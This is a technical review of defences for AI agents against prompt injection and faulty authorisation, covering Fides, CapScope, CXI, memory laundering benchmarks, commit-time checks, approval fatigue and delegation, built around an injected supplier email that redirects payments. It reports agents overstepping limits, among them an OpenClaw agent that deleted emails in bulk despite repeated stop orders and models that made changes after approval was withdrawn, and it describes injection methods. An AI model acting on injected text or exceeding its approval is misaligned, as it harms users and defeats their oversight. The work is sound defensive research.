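Fides, which Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, does not fix the whole program in advance. The acting model still chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier ones, but it sees some results only as the names of variables. The process has five steps:

1. The harness labels each field of a tool result as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
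2. If a field is less trusted than the conversation so far, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents.
4. If the task requires understanding the contents, a quarantined model can answer a question about them. The harness stores the answer in another variable with the same restrictions.
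5. The acting model can open a variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the variable's label.

Selective hiding slows label creep, since an untrusted email does not affect the conversation's label until the model opens it.

A policy then checks each tool call. For a consequential action, the strictest version requires both the choice of tool f and its arguments a₁ to aₙ to be trusted:

ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = trusted.

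Another policy lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The firm can also set a different requirement for each argument of a tool call. For example, an agent could send a summary of untrusted web pages as long as the recipient's address was trusted. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) bases its design, PACT, on these per-argument requirements.

Fides can also record how much information an answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an account number. A policy could therefore let an email trigger a payment to the account on file by answering "Is there a new invoice?", but not let it supply a different account. This is close to the influence the firm wants the supplier to have. But even one bit can do harm if the question is badly chosen. If the harness let the email answer "Has someone confirmed the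 new account?", a false yes would be enough to redirect the payment.

The researchers did not use these limited answers in their main tests, which ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one fixed type of attack. In those tests, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no policies, and 21 succeeded against Fides with its policies switched off. None succeeded against Fides with its policies on, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

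The result of zero depends on how the data was labeled. A field counted as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels already covered every place where an attack could appear. A firm would have to label its data without knowing those places in advance.

The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic agent without policies | Basic agent with policies | Fides with policies |
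|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding variables recovered some, but far from all, of the tasks that the policies had blocked. On average, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gain rose to 16 points. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls, so newer models would probably do better still. But even newer models could not complete the banking tasks that require following a file's instructions, because the policies block those tasks on purpose.

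Microsoft (2026) added Fides to its Agent Framework in May as an experimental feature that carries labels through tool calls and checks policies before sensitive tools run. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. In one scenario, a stranger posts a request in a public code project for information from a private one. An agent with access to both could copy the private information into a public comment. A rule about who may read each piece of information can block the comment regardless of how the request is worded.

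### Limiting whoever reads the instruction

Many programming agents divide a job among several sub-agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that gives each sub-agent only the permissions its part of the job needs. CapScope adds these limits to an existing programming agent called Pi.

Before the agent opens any file in the code repository, a model reads the user's request and a list of file names, then predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary software checks this prediction and turns it into a limit on what the agent can use throughout the job. The limit is stored where no model can change it, so text the agent reads later cannot expand it.

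Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of action (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a test of its arguments. A permission to write anywhere in the source directory, for example, has e = write and a φ that accepts any path inside that directory. When the main agent hands over part of the job, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. If D is the ceiling and C′ is the request, the sub-agent receives

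Σ = {c′ ∈ C′ : some c in D covers everything that c′ allows}.

The harness then checks every call against the permissions of the sub-agent that made it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix some failing login tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output to replace a signing key with one the attacker knows. The key is in an ordinary source file, so a list of forbidden files would not protect it. A policy for the whole job would not help either, because the job requires permission to edit source files. CapScope blocks the change because the sub-agent that read the test output has no permission to write.

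Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, using the model Qwen3.5-flash and putting malicious text in one of five places. They ran each combination three times, for 75 runs per system.

| Permissions | Runs in which the injected action happened | Repairs completed | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the user's powers | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 |
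| One policy written for the job | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 |

The single policy for the job is the most useful comparison, since both systems set their limits before reading any repository text. Under the single policy, every sub-agent had all the permissions the job needed, so the injected action remained possible in 33 runs. Dividing those permissions reduced this to three runs without lowering the number of completed repairs.

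The model itself was no safer, and it proposed the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs. It often did so repeatedly, which accounts for some of the extra time. Five runs reached the 15-minute time limit. The tool restrictions also caused some failed repairs. In two of the seven failures, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the necessary file. In two more, the sub-agent that ran the tests proposed the right edit, but the system never passed the edit to the sub-agent that could make it. The other three runs fixed the bug but then timed out.

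All three successful attacks came through a project instruction file that the main agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that injected text can influence how the main agent describes a sub-agent's job, and therefore which permissions the sub-agent gets. A permission can also be broader than the job needs, such as write access to a whole directory instead of one file.

CapScope limits the reader of an instruction, whereas origin-bound authority limits its source. If a sub-agent with permissions Σ reads text from origins o₁ to oₙ, its permissions guarantee the source limit only when

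Σ ⊆ A(o₁) ∩ … ∩ A(oₙ).

Limiting an agent's tools and limiting which text can instruct it have similar effects on the sub-agent that runs the tests, because it can do little else. The effects differ more for the sub-agent that edits the code. If a comment in the source file suggests a harmful change to that file, the sub-agent has permission to make it. The security tests covered only planted actions that the repair did not need, so they might miss a harmful edit to the file the sub-agent was supposed to change.

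A sub-agent that cannot carry out an injected request may still report it to the main agent, which can pass it to a sub-agent with more permissions. The clerk's firm could have one sub-agent read emails, without access to the payment tool, and another make payments. The first could not pay the criminal in March, but it could save the note. Five weeks later, the payment agent would read that note and have permission to pay.

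### Separate checks on the value, the effect and the decision

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, comes closer to limiting the source. The design, CXI for short, assumes that an attacker may have written any email, web page, tool output or stored memory that the agent reads. Before a tool call runs, the harness makes three checks:

- Each argument that selects, authorises or directs the action must come from a source entitled to supply that argument.
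- If the tool will interpret some content, such as a code change or a database command, trusted software works out what the content would do. The harness allows only that exact effect.
- The decision to act needs its own permission, which also covers when the action happens and whether it may happen again.

The three approvals refer to one record of the proposed action, which lists the tool, the arguments and the current state of whatever the action will change. If any of these changes after approval, the record no longer matches and the call fails. The permission works only once, so a retry cannot reuse it.

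Untrusted text can still supply useful details. Let W be text that an attacker could have written, X a protected argument, and D a value that trusted software has checked for that one argument. The rule is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X.

For instance, an agent may take the path of the file to repair from a failed test's log, once software has confirmed that the path is valid and within bounds. The log must not determine which tool the agent uses or whether a change is approved, even if it contains the word "approved". The agent can quote the log in a comment, but the quotation remains untrusted when another agent reads it.

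In the supplier case, the account number is a protected argument, and the email is untrusted. The software would let the criminal's account through if it checked only that the number had the right format, but would stop it if it looked for a recorded approval from the clerk. The separate check on the decision to act would keep a reminder from the supplier from causing the agent to pay the same invoice twice.

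Santos-Grueiro ran 400 programming tasks in test repositories. The agent completed 231 of them safely, and no action ran without the authority the policy required. Of the other 169 runs, 73 failed because the model's output was not in the required format, 61 because the harness did not authorise the proposed effect, and 35 because an authorised action did not complete the task. In another 720 AgentDojo runs across six test conditions, 199 finished safely. The full set of checks admitted 204 actions in that test, and none lacked authority.

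These zeros measure whether the harness followed its policy. A payment to the criminal would not count as a failure if the policy accepted any well-formed account number. The tests show that models need the check, though. In 300 adversarial cases, open-weight models had to choose between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and they chose the unauthorised one in 196. Explaining the rules in the prompt reduced this to 67. The harness stopped all of these actions before they ran.

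A smaller scripted test supports having three checks. A simplified version that looked mainly at where each argument came from stopped 12 of 20 attacks. A version with permissions for each argument, but no record of which permissions the agent had already used, stopped 10. The full design stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. Santos-Grueiro built the simplified versions, so their scores do not apply to PACT, CaMeL or Fides.

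### What keeps these designs from general use

Someone has to write the policies. Santos-Grueiro's covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and needed 141 tests for the software that checks values. A first review found 18 faults, half of them serious. Some involved treating an approval written in ordinary language as a real one, and others involved classing content that could change a system's behaviour as harmless data. A model can write the policy instead, as in Progent and CapScope, but it may leave out a permission the job needs or include one an attacker can use. CaMeL's programs are also hard to check in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python lets a value's type change while the program runs and lets errors change which code runs next, so it is hard to prove where data will go.

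A policy can specify less in advance when the task is open-ended. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, a system that sets permissions before reading the list may allow only tools that read. Ma and colleagues found that Progent did this on many such tasks. Progent kept attack success low, but a read-only agent cannot pay a bill on the list. The user can approve more permissions after the agent has read the list, but an attacker may have added to it by then.

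Planning ahead is particularly hard when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because it cannot know in advance what each window will show, and one wrong guess could spoil all the later steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared the programs that planning models wrote for different kinds of tasks. Programs for AgentDojo tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls and 52 lines of code. For tasks on a computer screen, a basic version of CaMeL needed 19.8 calls and 72 lines. A more careful version, which checked the screen before and after each action, needed 41.1 calls and 213 lines.

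Permitted actions can also do harm. CapScope may let a sub-agent run the project's tests, but the test program loads the project's own code, which the attacker may have written. CapScope's file-reading permissions do not fully protect secrets either, because the sub-agent can use permitted search commands to look in other files. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox as well.

Memory is another gap, because most of these designs assume their starting inputs are trustworthy. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and Fides does the same with the user's messages and the system prompt. If the harness adds remembered notes to any of these, as Vaughan says Codex does with its developer instructions, the supplier's text reaches the planning model with the clerk's authority. CaMeL's planner could then write the new account number directly into its program, and the interpreter would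 not mark it as untrusted. For the same reason, a capability-style rule that assumed clean memory stopped none of the attacks in Louck's test.

CXI does not rely on this assumption. Santos-Grueiro treats stored memories as text an attacker may have influenced, and the harness rejects any protected value whose history is missing or out of date. This would stop the payment based on the March note. It would also stop a payment to a new account that the clerk had confirmed by phone, unless the harness had recorded the confirmation in a form its software could check.

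## How can an instruction properly gain, keep or lose authority?

Any record of the clerk's confirmation must show exactly what the clerk agreed to, and the harness must detect when the agreement no longer holds.

### "Follow the steps in this email"

Strict binding to origin forbids some requests that users make every day. Suppose the clerk reads the supplier's March email and tells the agent to follow the steps in it. By itself, the email authorizes the agent only to ask the clerk a question. But the clerk has the authority to change a supplier's bank details and has just told the agent to do so.

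OpenAI (2025) sets out its instruction hierarchy in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an earlier version, which by default treats instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool output as information rather than orders. Zvi takes "default" to mean that the model should behave differently if the user asks. The default alone does not settle how much authority the user's request gives those instructions.

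Li and Wen (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that security benchmarks had neglected helpful instructions from third parties. They wrote 560 attack cases and 60 open-ended tasks about shopping, programming and daily life. Some of the tasks depend on such instructions. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks and found that only 18 requests specified everything, while 30 left out a detail and 12 left the action itself open.

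Almost all of the ten defences that Li and Wen tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded and the agent completed no tasks. Missing policies may partly explain that result, because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. Ma and colleagues gave this requirement as their reason for not running CaMeL on AgentDyn themselves.

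To act on the clerk's request safely, the harness has to know which text the clerk meant, which actions it may now cause, and for how long. If a person g passes a set of actions E to a text s until time T, the text's authority until then is

A(s) ∪ (E ∩ A(g)),

unless g withdraws the permission earlier. The intersection means that nobody can pass on authority they do not have.

For the clerk, s should be the email as it stood when the clerk read it, excluding later replies and any linked web pages. E is harder to determine because the clerk probably meant the agent to update the supplier's bank details, but may not have considered that the email would redirect every future invoice. The clerk gave no time limit, so the safest reading is that the permission ends with today's task. If the clerk had not read the email at all, the same request would let the supplier choose the steps. The harness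 cannot determine from the request whether the clerk read the email, but it can list the consequential steps for the clerk to approve.

### Blanket, per-action and value-specific approval

The clerk could approve the payment in three ways.

| Approval | What the clerk agrees to | Effect in the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket | All payments, from now on | The £8,000 goes to the new account without a question, and so do later invoices |
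| Per action | This one payment | The £8,000 goes out if the clerk agrees, and the next invoice brings another question |
| Value-specific | Payments to this supplier at one stated account, up to a monthly limit and until a stated date | Invoices go to that account without a question, but a different account brings a new one |

Blanket approval saves the most time but gives the least protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "always allow" settings as silently widening what the system trusts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

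An agent can also apply a narrow approval too broadly if the harness stores it carelessly. *Approval Laundering* (2026) uses the term temporal laundering for cases where the agent reuses a user's approval from an earlier session without asking again. In a related failure, the agent gets the same effect through a different tool that nobody approved. For example, an approval to pay the new account should not let the agent write that account into the supplier register.

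Value-specific approval suits recurring invoices best because it fixes the account to be paid, which is the detail the criminal wants to change. It works only if the clerk has checked the account before approving it. Otherwise the criminal receives every payment until the permission expires, so the limit and the end date matter.

Users who write rules in advance may still have to make decisions later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the user's requests. One group approved every action, another relied on a model to pass safe actions and refer the rest to them, and a third set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four kinds of consequence.

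The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that had to approve every action and 53.9% for the group with the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 followed a participant's approval. Some participants may have wanted the insurance, so these approvals may not all have been mistakes. The difference between the group with rules and the group with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

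### The right person and the wrong permission

A permission from the right person may still not cover an action. If the clerk approves the new account and later withdraws the approval, both messages are correctly labeled "user confirmed", so an agent that remembers only the approval could still act on it.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) presents EAL-Bench, which measures such errors. The lunch-and-refreshments case that Vaughan describes comes from this paper. Each test has a history of 5 to 18 blocks, in which people grant, change and withdraw permissions for purchases, responses to security incidents or financial trades. The history also contains outdated statements, and remarks from people who cannot grant permissions. No test includes an attacker.

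A model called the writer turns the history into a memory. A second model, the executor, receives only that memory and a request, then chooses an action. Ordinary software replays the valid permission changes in a hidden ledger to work out whether the request is authorised. The requests come in pairs that differ in one relevant detail, such as the amount or the type of purchase, and only one in each pair is authorised.

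The researchers tested seven writers, including Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3, with two executors, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both executors made no errors when given accurate memories, so their later mistakes can be traced to the memories. Some writers read the whole history at once. Others updated the previous memory with each new block and never saw the older blocks again. The memories were either free text or typed records with fixed fields for details such as the approver, the limit and the expiry date.

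For an unauthorised request, let F = 1 if the memory wrongly lists the action as permitted, and G = 1 if the executor carries it out. The share of unauthorised requests that fail in this way is

P(F = 1) × P(G = 1 | F = 1).

With typed, incremental memory, the first factor was 45.4% in finance, 25.9% in procurement and 10.5% in cybersecurity, and 23.2% across all unauthorised requests. The second factor was 99.0% in 390 trials across the three areas, slightly above Vaughan's figure. When the researchers replaced the faulty memories with accurate ones and changed nothing else, the executors took the unauthorised action in only one of the 390 trials. Switching executors made almost no difference, so a more careful model at the payment stage would probably not have helped.

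The table shows average results across the three areas, as percentages.

| How the writer made the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, whole history at once | 1.3 | 97.4 |
| Free text, incremental | 14.9 | 90.2 |
| Typed records, whole history at once | 0.8 | 95.9 |
| Typed records, incremental | 27.7 | 94.5 |
| Typed, incremental, told to record only an authorised approver's grants | 13.5 | 92.2 |
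| Typed, incremental, rebuilt from the whole history every three blocks | 4.3 | 96.0 |

Incremental writers did much worse because they carried each mistake forward. Tidy records did not prevent this, and typed incremental memory had the highest rate of unauthorised actions in all three areas.

In procurement and finance, writers mostly went wrong by treating a repeated statement as a new permission. In a controlled test, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when an old permission was not repeated in the history, and for 17.5% when it was repeated twice. In cybersecurity, the usual problem was that the writer produced a badly formed record, so the software rejected the update and the old permission stayed in force.

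Writers also wrongly treated the agent's own activity log as evidence of permission. When the researchers fed the log back into memory, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with four when the added lines had no relevant content. After one payment to the criminal, the agent could therefore take the record of that payment as permission to make another.

### Repairing the record

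Cerruti and colleagues tested source filtering, which kept a record only if every source it cited was valid and came from someone entitled to grant permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3% of requests, but authorised actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. The memory still listed 5.4% of the unauthorised actions as permitted. The filter missed these records because the right person had granted something, but the writer had got its scope, dates or withdrawal wrong.

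In another design, the writer only extracted what had changed in each block. Software added these changes to a permanent log and calculated the current permissions from it. This cut unauthorised actions from 23.4% to 9.3%, but also cut authorised ones from 93.0% to 68.6%. The calculation was reliable, but the writer sometimes failed to extract a change. A missed grant blocked legitimate work, and a missed withdrawal left an old permission active.

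Rebuilding the memory from the full history gave the best results but used up to three times as much writer input. Its benefit can disappear quickly. In one small procurement test, unauthorised actions occurred 2.5% of the time when the rebuild came after the last misleading statements, and 48.1% of the time when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. A firm that relies on rebuilding would do best to do it just before a payment.

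Telling the writers to record only permissions from authorised approvers helped in procurement and finance. But in cybersecurity, it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the writers then produced more badly formed updates.

Keeping the full history does not fully solve the problem either. Executors working directly from it carried out no unauthorised purchases, but they carried out 33.6% of the unauthorised security actions and 13.0% of the unauthorised trades. All the cases are synthetic and contain deliberately confusing statements, so the rates do not predict how often a firm's agent would fail.

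### The agent that lost its "ask first" rule

Cerruti and colleagues cite a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent look through her email inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its history, and by her account it lost the instruction in the process. It then began deleting emails in bulk.

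The loss of that instruction cannot explain everything, because the screenshots show the agent carrying on while Yue told it several times to stop. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later exchange in which the agent said it remembered her rule and had broken it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because she had just repeated the rule in her question.

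The agent also reported that it had saved the rule to its memory file. That does not fix the weakness, since the rule is still text that the model may drop or ignore. A gate that blocked every deletion without a recorded approval would have worked even after the agent had forgotten the instruction.

### Checking again when the action becomes permanent

Even an accurate record can go out of date between the agent's check and its action. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the final check happens in the same indivisible step as the change itself. At that moment, five conditions must hold:

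- The permission is still in force.
- The facts it depended on have not changed.
- Any earlier steps it required are complete.
- It covers exactly this action, target and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the task or the part of it that led to the action.

For the £8,000 payment, the clerk's approval must still be in effect, the supplier's record must be the version the clerk saw, and any second approver must have signed. The payee and amount must match the approval, and the payment run must still be active.

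All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the clerk approves paying an invoice to "the account on file". Somebody then changes the account, and the clerk approves the payment again but later withdraws this second approval. The first approval is still in force and the new account is now the one on file, so a program that checked these facts separately would pay the new account. Yet no approval still in force was ever given for it. If C is the set of approvals offered for an action x, the rule is therefore

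allowed(x) ⟺ there is a J in C that meets all five conditions for x.

The failures have already happened in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen did not show. In the other five, an approval still applied after a change, for example when somebody rewrote an approved script.

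Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models detect such changes on their own. The models' instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when no outside check blocked it.

| Model | No signal | Told about the change | Could look up the status |
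|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused some tasks as possible cybersecurity work. The first column is partly unfair to the models because in 22 of the 36 cases they had no tool that could reveal the change. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorised change eight times and Sonnet 5.5 nine times. The stronger models nearly always stopped when told, but most did not reliably check for themselves.

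No unauthorised change went through when the service made the check, but that follows from the design because the service and the scoring used the same rule. A programming test gives better evidence that agents can still be useful after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs and tried to publish the results after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. All 12 attempts went through with a check only on the code version, and none did with the full check. In 11 of 12 runs with the full check, the agent published to a test site that it had separate permission to use.

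A payment is harder, because the firm holds the approval and the bank moves the money. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use permit with an expiry time. The service that makes the change uses up the permit as it does so. If the clerk withdraws approval after the permit is issued, the payment can still happen until the permit expires. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but makes delays more likely to block legitimate payments.

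Santos-Grueiro proved the main guarantees with a proof-checking program, assuming that the policy lists every relevant fact and that no change can bypass the check. The check cannot detect when the clerk has approved the wrong account.

### How carefully people check

Many of these designs turn to the user when nothing else can establish permission, as TMA-NM does when it lacks two independent trusted confirmations.

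People approve most of the actions that agents propose. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. More direct evidence comes from a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

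Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with its auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

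According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have described approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it on purpose. A criminal could send the clerk's firm many harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

Better prompts help people review an agent's actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to judge six safe and six unsafe actions proposed by an agent. In one example, a user lets the agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent then proposes sending the auditor a file. The recipient is correct, but the agent had copied full invoice records into the file several steps earlier.

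| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved (%) | Safe actions approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the overall effect and its causes linked | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they made only 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes.

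A useful screen would show the clerk that the account number is new, that it came from the March email and that nobody has recorded a phone check. The harness should supply these facts from its own records, because the attacker may have influenced the agent's explanation. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in a seller's product information that led a GPT-5 assistant to promote the product using what it knew about the user. In one of three test environments, this raised the rate at which users authorised the seller's choice by an average of 77.4 percentage points. The users were simulated, so the effect on real people may be much smaller.

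The firm could also replace the approval button with a blank field, where the clerk types the account number that the supplier gives over the phone. The harness would then compare that number with the one in the email. This would take longer than a click, but the clerk would find it much harder to skip the call. None of these studies tested such a step.

### Passing authority to another agent

An agent that hands work to a sub-agent also has to pass on some of its authority. *Approval Laundering* lists a failure in which the sub-agent simply inherits an approval that the user gave to the main agent. CapScope avoids this by giving each sub-agent separate permissions.

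Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, set out what a longer chain requires. Each party may pass on all or part of its own permission, but never more. If A₀ is the clerk's authority and Aᵢ is what the i-th agent in the chain receives, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ.

Each link must also be separately revocable, and records must show who passed permission to whom. If the clerk lets an agent use the firm's bank login, the bank cannot distinguish the agent's payments from the clerk's, and the clerk cannot cut off the agent without changing the login. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation rather than delegation. They also argue that an agent that may exist for only a few seconds can never be the responsible party, so the chain must lead back to a person or company.

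A rule against passing on permissions can leave records that don't show who acted, because an agent that needs help may share its login or forward the other agent's requests as its own. Bucci and colleagues would let agents delegate and make narrow delegation easy. They also warn that a broad permission, such as one covering many accounts, brings back the confused deputy problem, because somebody else may choose which account the agent uses. The agent should therefore limit its permission to the one account it intends to use before acting.

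In the supplier case, the main agent might give a payment agent permission to pay this invoice, up to £8,000, to the account on file, by the end of the day. The permission would end early if the clerk cancelled the task. If the payment agent then found the March note, it could not pay the new account, because its permission covers only the account on file. The main agent could not approve the change either, because the clerk never gave it that authority. The agents would have to ask the clerk, and say that the new account number came from an email.
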